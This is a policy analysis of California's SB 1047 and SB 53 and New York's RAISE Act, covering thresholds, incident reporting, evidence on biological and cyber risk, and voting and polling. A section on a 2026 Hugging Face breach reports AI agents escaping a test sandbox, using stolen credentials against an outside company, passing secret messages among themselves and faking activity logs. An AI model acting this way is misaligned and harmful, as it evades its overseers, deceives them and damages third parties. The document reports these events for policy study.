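Newsom vetoed the amended bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He didn't object to the phrase "mass casualties" or to the $500 million threshold.

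He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. And he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define that phrase, but it presumably means evidence about what AI models can do and how fast they are improving.

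Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office. He wrote that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text. Mowshowitz also found the veto message hard to reconcile with the bill, because Newsom had demanded safety protocols and SB 1047 mainly required the developers of very expensive models to write, publish and follow them.

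Newsom's point about smaller models was fair, but it was an argument for a broader bill. It also can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two bills differed far more in what they required of developers than in how they selected models. Newsom would hardly have signed SB 53 with SB 1047's duties still in it, though by then he also had the evidence he had asked for.

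### The working group's report

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on the trajectory analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. She led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

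In its final report, published in June 2025, the group advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. A model that can guide a beginner past the step where most attempts at making a pathogen fail adds much more risk than one that only repeats what an hour of searching would turn up.

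As evidence, the report quoted the companies' own safety documents. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong enough at cyberattacks to set off the company's early warning. These statements were closer to the empirical evidence Newsom wanted than anything in the debate over SB 1047, but they came from the companies the law would regulate.

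The group knew about that weakness. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and recommended that developers disclose more about their risks. But it wrote that transparency was "not sufficient" because a developer can disclose only what it knows. It argued that outside evaluators would be more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and would have no commercial ties to the company. It also recommended reporting to the government when something goes wrong, and protecting employees who reveal dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law.

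### What replaced the duty to prevent harm

In the spring of 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the working group reported. The July column below includes the changes he accepted at a committee hearing that month, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them. The $10 million figure comes from the staff's September analysis.

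| Subject | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasons | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | The developer must disclose whether it can | No rule |
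| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Largest fine on a developer | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million |

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through most steps in making a dangerous virus, and a large developer releases it anyway. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release because the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the court would look at the developer's own framework. The state could seek a fine if the developer skipped safeguards that the framework called for. But if the framework allowed the release and the developer described its assessment honestly, the developer would have complied with the act.

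Under SB 53, the developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that found its own safety thresholds inconvenient could raise them and explain why. The explanation might embarrass it in front of customers, employees and journalists, and SB 53 relies on that possibility for much of the enforcement that SB 1047 had assigned to the courts.

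#### Audits

The working group had stressed independent evaluation, and in July 2025 Wiener agreed to require yearly audits of whether large developers were following their own safety protocols. The requirement wouldn't have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Committee staff argued for it partly by citing New York's RAISE Act, which they said required audits. But they linked to an earlier amendment of the act, so the version New York's legislature passed may not have required them.

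By September the bill no longer required audits. The final act requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and to state in its transparency report how far they were involved. Apparently a developer could report that they weren't involved at all. The bill was now further from the working group's report than it had been in July, on a point the group had called essential. Compliance audits could have caught a company that ignored its own framework, though they wouldn't have stopped it from adopting a weak one.

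#### Incident reports

The July version would have required a report whenever anyone gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The final act requires one only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model without hurting anyone, the developer would have had 15 days to tell the state under the July version, but wouldn't have to report the theft under the final act. This was a serious loss, because stolen weights can't be recalled, and a report made after someone has used them to hurt people comes too late to help.

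The drafters also dropped property damage as a trigger for reporting loss of control, and they limited reports of deception to cases that show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception is still the only category that a developer must report before anyone is hurt, so it is the closest thing in the act to an early warning of loss of control.

In July, Wiener had also agreed to make developers report the first time a model crossed certain danger thresholds they had set for themselves. This isn't among the four categories of incident in the final act. The July version would also have made large developers publish their assessments of the risk from models they use internally before release. Under the final act, they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the summaries stay confidential.

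#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can also report a violation of the act. A large developer violates the act when it breaks its own framework, so the law protects these employees if they report that managers skipped a promised safety test.

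The July version of the bill protected more whistleblowers. Contractors lost their protection before the final vote, so the act doesn't cover an outside specialist hired to attack a company's model and look for weaknesses. It also doesn't cover an engineer who isn't responsible for safety, though other California law still protects workers who report illegal conduct. These limits matter more without audits, because insiders are now most likely to discover that a company's conduct doesn't match what it published.

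#### Fines

Between July and September the drafters cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest subject to the heaviest duties, and trivial for the biggest developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for 60 days to fix any violation before the state could impose a penalty, but the drafters didn't grant this.

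### New York gives up its ban

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. Under that version, large developers could not deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The chapter amendment of March 2026 replaced that approach with California's. Morrison Foerster's list of duties in the amended act doesn't include a ban on dangerous releases. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact details, not how dangerous the model is.

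Morrison Foerster also confirmed that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had passed in June 2025. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment defined large developers by revenue above $500 million instead of by computing power, so a well-funded startup with a frontier model but few sales could escape the heaviest duties. The amendment also moved enforcement to January 2027.

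New York still has some things that California gave up or never had, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a supervisory office that can demand additional reports. The office is the most valuable thing New York's sponsors got, because it could tighten the reporting rules without a new law. The sponsors lost their ban on dangerous releases, as did Wiener in California, who had given up a new agency in 2024 to save his. Unlike SB 53, the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

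### Advocates who fear extinction

Some of the people most worried about extinction accepted the 2024 compromises on SB 1047. Mowshowitz was alarmed about the fines but concluded that the amended bill was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, called the Assembly's vote "a landmark moment for AI safety" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Hendrycks said the field needed "workable solutions" as models became more powerful. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called the bill a critical step towards responsible development.

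The veto was harder for them to accept. In the statement from Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's sister organisation, called it "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats from AI may appear quickly. Geoffrey Hinton had supported SB 1047 because he thought the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". SB 53 is much weaker, and in most cases developers don't have to report anything until someone has been injured, which is a poor fit for a threat that may develop quickly.

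Even so, much of the movement supported SB 53, which Encode Justice sponsored. The registered supporters in September 2025 included the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI Futures Project, whose members forecast the arrival of superhuman AI. These groups openly discuss extinction, but the bill never mentions it. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so a few may have registered their support for an earlier version that still included audits, not for the final text.

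Two of the best-known groups that fear extinction are missing from the list of supporters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and PauseAI, a campaign group, both want an international agreement between governments to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. None of the three bills limited how powerful a model could be. Even SB 1047 would have let a company train a model of any size if it took reasonable care. Someone who believes that no company yet knows how to control a superhuman system would think that a duty to publish safety plans doesn't address the main danger. Their absence from the list doesn't mean that MIRI and PauseAI opposed the bill, and they may have put their effort elsewhere.

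Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, gave the most detailed case for SB 53 as a first step. In its letter to the committee, it welcomed disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It acknowledged that the bill would formalise what it and many other large developers already did, but argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete as their models became more powerful. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a law it already complied with, but its argument is good, because companies are more likely to break voluntary promises once keeping them becomes expensive. The argument would be stronger if the act didn't let companies weaken their frameworks as long as they publish a justification.

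Whether the trade was good depends largely on what transparency leads to. Mowshowitz thought transparency was the main thing SB 1047 added to existing law. If he was right, SB 53 kept much of what mattered, and the documents it makes public could give a later legislature the evidence to pass something stronger. But a weak law could also become the model for other states, and there is some early evidence of this in New York. Its legislature had passed a ban on dangerous releases before Newsom signed SB 53, and nine months later the state dropped the ban to match California.

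## Whether the named harms are still hypothetical

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 admitted that existing AI models lacked the abilities the bill described, and opponents called its dangers hypothetical. Two more years of evidence are now available. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, states that risks once thought hypothetical have become "serious, documented concerns". Some contributors have an interest in the matter. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

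Whether the named harms are still hypothetical depends on whether the evidence has to show a capability, an incident or mass harm. A capability is something a model can do in a test. An incident occurs when a model does something harmful or unauthorised that affects people outside the test. Mass harm is an event above a bill's harm threshold, such as SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model can have a dangerous capability for years without causing an incident, and many incidents can occur without mass harm.

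### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants were recruited from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a laboratory on five tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is one that biologists use as a research tool, and it isn't known to cause disease.

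About half the volunteers could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a volunteer completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 volunteers with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76 percent of the time.

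AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

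The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The volunteers had an equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models may do better.

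Even so, the result counts against the most alarming reading of OpenAI's warning. Two months before the trial began, the company had said its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, and those models were among the ones participants could use. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it would probably have detected a dramatic effect.

SB 53's weapons route covers expert-level help for anyone, from a beginner to a group that already has trained staff and a laboratory. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document it published with those models, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial,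 because a well-resourced group would have less trouble with the manual work that most of the volunteers failed at, though it is a company's judgement of its own product.

Zoe Lofgren complained in 2024 that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models creating weapons. That is still a reasonable description of the public evidence on biological weapons, although nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

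### Cyberattacks

The evidence of capability is much stronger for cyberattacks. In controlled tests in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, reports this and cites an April evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the flaws, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic didn't release the model to the general public, but gave selected companies and infrastructure organisations early access so they could repair their software first.

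An unknown software flaw is dangerous because nobody has written a fix for it. Suppose a model found one in software that 10,000 companies use, and an attack exploiting it did $110,000 of damage to each. The total of $1.1 billion would exceed SB 53's threshold if a court treated the attack as a single incident. The companies' defenders can use the same ability to look for flaws before an attacker does.

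In August 2026, OpenAI warned that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. In September, OpenAI classified the model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. The warning is more credible because OpenAI delayed some of its own work, although a company can benefit from claiming that its product is powerful.

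The designation still describes only what Astra could do. It doesn't show that Astra has attacked anyone, or that an attack would cost $1 billion. By then, however, other OpenAI models had attacked a company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had done it during an internal test of their hacking skills.

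OpenAI had isolated the models in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to enter parts of its production systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. It detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test.

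METR researchers, who had access with OpenAI's agreement, reported in late August that the agents had also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The attack fits Anjney Midha's 2024 description of AI as a way for attackers to use familiar methods faster. According to Hugging Face's analysis, most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but the models exposed weaknesses much faster than any human. Midha's remedy of pursuing the attackers fits this case badly, because no human attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target and the authorities could pursue only the developer.

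OpenAI had built the sandbox to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and harmed a company that had no part in the test. This was a loss of control, even though it had nothing to do with hostility to humans and the models seem to have been trying to do well on a test. The breach doesn't show how a released chatbot would behave, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them.

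Other companies then found similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and identified three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not needed to break out. Meta also disclosed incidents, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. By November, Governor Newsom's office was citing "dozens of recent incidents" of models escaping tests and exploiting outside platforms, in a release that Random Lengths News reprinted as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

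Wiener told Mission Local in September that critics had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He has a strong case on loss of control against those who treated an AI system acting outside its instructions as a fantasy. He doesn't yet have a strong case on mass casualties, because the Hugging Face breach caused none. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the August 2024 letter against SB 1047, said they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still wanted federal regulation, and the breach doesn't refute that position.

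### The breach under SB 53

In the Hugging Face breach, models apparently did two of the three things in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The damage was far too small to meet the rest of the definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes it as limited monetary harm with no physical injury.

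That left the duty to report critical safety incidents. The table applies all four kinds to the breach.

| Kind of critical safety incident | What SB 53 requires | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
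| Deception of the developer | Deception that subverts controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

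Whether the deception category applied is less clear than those statements suggest. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception, and only when the developer designed the test to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it.

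In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, since the models might just have used every available means of solving the task. METR's later findings make deception much easier to argue, because an agent that fakes its activity log misleads anyone who relies on it. Snow testified about two weeks before METR published those findings.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was too remote from mass injury or $1 billion in damage to meet it easily. But hundreds of agents had worked together, hidden some of what they were doing and broken into a real company's servers. A group of agents that did the same to a power company could do far more damage. Snow's conclusion was reasonable given what was public in August, but a regulator with METR's report could defend the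 opposite conclusion.

Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that the rule is circular. Officials often can't tell whether an incident shows increased risk until they have the details that a reporting duty is supposed to give them. According to the legislature's findings in SB 53, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, incident reports are meant to help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

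The public learned about the Hugging Face breach because the two companies chose to disclose it. Even the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have required a report, because it still covered loss of control that damaged property, and a court might have counted the harm to Hugging Face's systems as property damage. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible, since its penalties could apply when a developer violated its safety duties and property was damaged as a result, but the state would have had to prove that OpenAI had violated one of those duties.

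OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law by having developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face breach and doesn't mention deaths or dollars. In November, a panel Newsom convened recommended that the state expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom wanted legislators to pass a bill based on the panel's work within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

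Other laws may still apply to the breach. In the same week as the panel's report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A court could find the company liable for incidents it had no duty to report under SB 53.

### What a year without a catastrophe would show

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Wiener, Bores and Illinois state representative Daniel Didech called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot". The phrase implies that small incidents make a large one more likely, or at least more believable. Opponents can answer that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and that lawmakers should wait for harm on that scale before treating it as a real prospect.

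Waiting to see whether AI disasters happen would reveal little about the risk for a long time. If AI caused a disaster above SB 53's threshold once every ten years on average, about nine years in ten would pass without one. One year without such a disaster would be strong evidence only against a much higher rate, about three or more a year. It also wouldn't show whether the danger was small or the companies' precautions were working.

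A run of minor incidents gives little reassurance for a similar reason. Suppose one containment failure in a thousand led to mass harm. The chance of at least one such case would be only about 4 percent after 40 failures and about 63 percent after 1,000. The real proportion is unknown and could be much lower, but more incidents still mean more chances of mass harm, even if all of them so far have been minor.

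Evidence short of a disaster can count against the drafters' claims, although an opponent might object that they are impossible to disprove because the drafters can call any quiet period luck. The case for worrying about novice bioterrorists would be weaker if Hong and colleagues had run a larger trial with current models and still found no benefit from AI. Worries about loss of control would also be weaker if developers had looked back through their tests and found no escapes, but when Anthropic looked, it found three cases of unauthorised access.

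The incidents also affect what SB 53 requires of developers now. The act covers only "foreseeable" risks. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could foresee its models breaking out of a test and attacking another company. That argument would be very hard to make today, and a developer would struggle to defend an assessment of internal-use risks that ignored this kind of escape.

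California will soon have its own count of incidents, though it will probably be incomplete. Developers can submit reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary. If the office keeps to the reading Snow gave in August, the first summary will leave out the Hugging Face breach.

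## Whether concrete thresholds won political support

If the drafters chose deaths and dollars partly to widen their coalition, the choice should have helped them with legislators, companies and voters, who might take a bill about 50 casualties as a sober public-safety measure but see one about extinction as a fringe cause. None of the three bills used the word "extinction", so there is no vote on an extinction bill to compare them with. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of who supported which version and the reasons they gave.

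At least one group of officials used SB 1047's high harm threshold to reassure legislators that the bill was moderate. In a June 2024 analysis, the Assembly privacy committee's staff called the bill's requirements "not onerous". They argued that it would keep a model off the market only in extreme cases, where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

### The votes

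The table gives the main floor votes on texts that put safety duties on developers. The SB 53 figures come from LegiScan, and the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) confirms the last of them. The New York figures come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

| Vote | Result | Casualties in the definition | Ban on dangerous releases |
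|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 | "Mass casualties", no number | Yes |
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 48–16 | "Mass casualties", no number | Yes |
| SB 1047, final Senate vote, August 2024 | 30–9 | "Mass casualties", no number | Yes |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | More than 50 | No |
| SB 53, final Senate vote, September 2025 | 29–8 | More than 50 | No |
| RAISE Act, Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | 100 or more | Yes |
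| RAISE Act chapter amendment, Senate, January 2026 | 58–1 | More than 50 | No |

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the transparency rules in July. People sometimes cite that vote as proof that the new approach was popular, but it doesn't show support for rules that weren't yet in the bill. An Assembly committee approved the expanded bill without opposition in July, and the first vote against it came on August 29. Eight senators opposed it in the final Senate vote.

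California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 30–9 and SB 53 by 29–8. SB 53 had a precise casualty figure and much lighter duties, but neither change seems to have won more support there. In the Assembly, eleven more members voted for SB 53 than for SB 1047, and nine fewer voted against it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly. SB 53 received more than that and SB 1047 fell six votes short, although the legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than forty years.

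New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1 when it included a ban on dangerous releases, and later passed the amendment removing that ban by the same vote. The casualty threshold halved between the two votes. The second vote is weaker evidence of political support, because legislative leaders had already agreed to the change.

These totals are weak evidence of what persuaded legislators. Democrats held at least three-quarters of the seats in both California chambers in both years and could pass either bill without Republican votes, although Senator Scott Wiener's office called the SB 53 vote bipartisan. The legislature also passed SB 1047, which used an undefined term for casualties, and that bill failed because the governor vetoed it. Since both bills passed the legislature, any effect their wording had on legislators did not determine which one became law.

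When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved SB 53 by 12–1, it also had a staff analysis from the same day that quoted the 2023 extinction statement in a passage on loss of control. Despite the threshold of 50 casualties, the analysis grouped loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users among the "more speculative risks". Neither the quotation nor the label "speculative" visibly hurt the bill. However, opponents could attack the word "extinction" much more effectively in a statute than in a staff analysis that few voters will read.

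### What the companies objected to and endorsed

Anthropic's change of position on SB 1047 is unusually informative because it involved one company and one bill over a few weeks. In July 2024, the company offered support only if Wiener amended the bill. After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Those amendments kept the $500 million figure and the term "mass casualties", so the harm threshold can't explain why Anthropic came to view the bill more favorably.

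Anthropic's letter on SB 53 a year later shows the same priorities. It mentioned the definition once, as covering "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", without giving the casualty or dollar threshold. All its reasons for supporting the bill concerned what companies would have to do and which companies the law would cover.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but welcomed SB 53, when Newsom signed it, as a path towards harmony with federal rules. Meta called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". The companies' public reasons were again about duties and consistency.

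Elon Musk is a partial exception. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it. He compared AI with other products that governments regulate because they may endanger the public. His argument was close to the public-safety case the drafters hoped to make, but he had talked about AI as a threat to humanity for a decade, so he had little need for a dollar threshold to take the danger seriously.

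Opponents won several exclusions from the definition. But in the objections the committee printed in September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations didn't ask for a casualty figure higher than 50 or a dollar figure above $1 billion. They objected to the fines, the reporting deadline, the treatment of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the decision to regulate by company revenue.

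The vocabulary of catastrophic harm had spread to the trade groups, who argued in the same letter that the bill ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models" and should address all models capable of such harm. They had an obvious tactical reason, since pointing to danger from small developers also undercuts rules aimed at large ones. Even so, opponents in 2024 had called such dangers speculative fiction, and this coalition now cited them as a reason to amend the bill.

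### Unions and other supporters

More than 50 groups registered their support for SB 53, compared with 41 for SB 1047 in April 2024. SB 53's supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Service Employees International Union's state council and the ironworkers. The last two had also supported SB 1047, as had the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, so organised labour's support didn't depend on a bill having a casualty figure.

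SB 53 offered unions more direct benefits. It gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the consortium planning the state's computing cluster, and it protected certain employees who report dangers. The University of California, another registered supporter, stood to house the cluster.

Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy also registered support. They usually focus on children and personal data, which the harm definition doesn't cover. They may have valued the bill as a first step in regulating the industry, or trusted its sponsors. The list of supporters doesn't show which groups liked the definition of catastrophic risk and which had no view of it.

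### Polls with different questions

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians on SB 1047 three times in the summer of 2024. Support was 59 percent in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August, with margins of error of about four to five points. In the last poll, 13 percent were opposed. That poll described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused "catastrophic harm" and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions.

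The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned its own poll and found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. The poll question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and companies moving jobs out of California. It left out the bill's purpose. The reference to small startups was misleading, given the bill's $100 million cost test.

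Support differed by 42 points between the Chamber's poll and the institute's last one. The samples weren't identical, but most of that gap must come from the questions. Neither question mentioned mass casualties or $500 million. The institute gave respondents only a reason to support the bill, while the Chamber told them only about its drawbacks. The polls therefore show mainly that many voters had no settled view of SB 1047 and responded to the description they were given.

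Two polls linked to sponsors of SB 1047 also don't show whether concrete thresholds won support. A survey for the Center for AI Safety, one of the sponsors, found that 77 percent of Californians supported making companies test AI models for safety risks, an idea that is popular under almost any definition of risk. A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, the national affiliate of another sponsor, put support at 78 percent, but it surveyed registered voters across the United States, not just in California.

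National polling on AI rules has found similar levels of support without mentioning catastrophe. News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety standards even if development slowed. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so respondents could have agreed because they worried about stolen bank passwords rather than bioweapons.

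The word "extinction" doesn't seem to put off the public either. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked more than 2,000 US adults about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and nearly six in ten agreed with it. Agreeing with a sentence doesn't commit a respondent to anything, and the same people might have opposed a law based on it. But if the drafters avoided the word because they thought most voters would find it absurd, this result suggests they were too cautious.

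### What framing experiments have tested

A framing experiment tests the effect of wording by randomly giving people different descriptions and comparing their answers. An ordinary poll can't do this because everyone hears the same description. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran the best-known framing experiments on AI risk, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Across three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some read about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, others about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the rest about its benefits.

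Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, a charge close to the one Li and Lofgren had made against SB 1047. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk. Reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, at least over the short span of a survey.

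The result is of limited help with the bills' wording. The researchers measured worry about AI, but not whether people would support a particular law or trust the person proposing it, which a legislator needs to know. They also compared existential risk with harms like bias, which the three bills leave out. An AI-assisted nerve agent attack that kills 60 people falls between the two categories. If voters treat it as another remote catastrophe, drafters gain little support by writing about 50 casualties instead of extinction, because the public is more worried about harms that are already happening.

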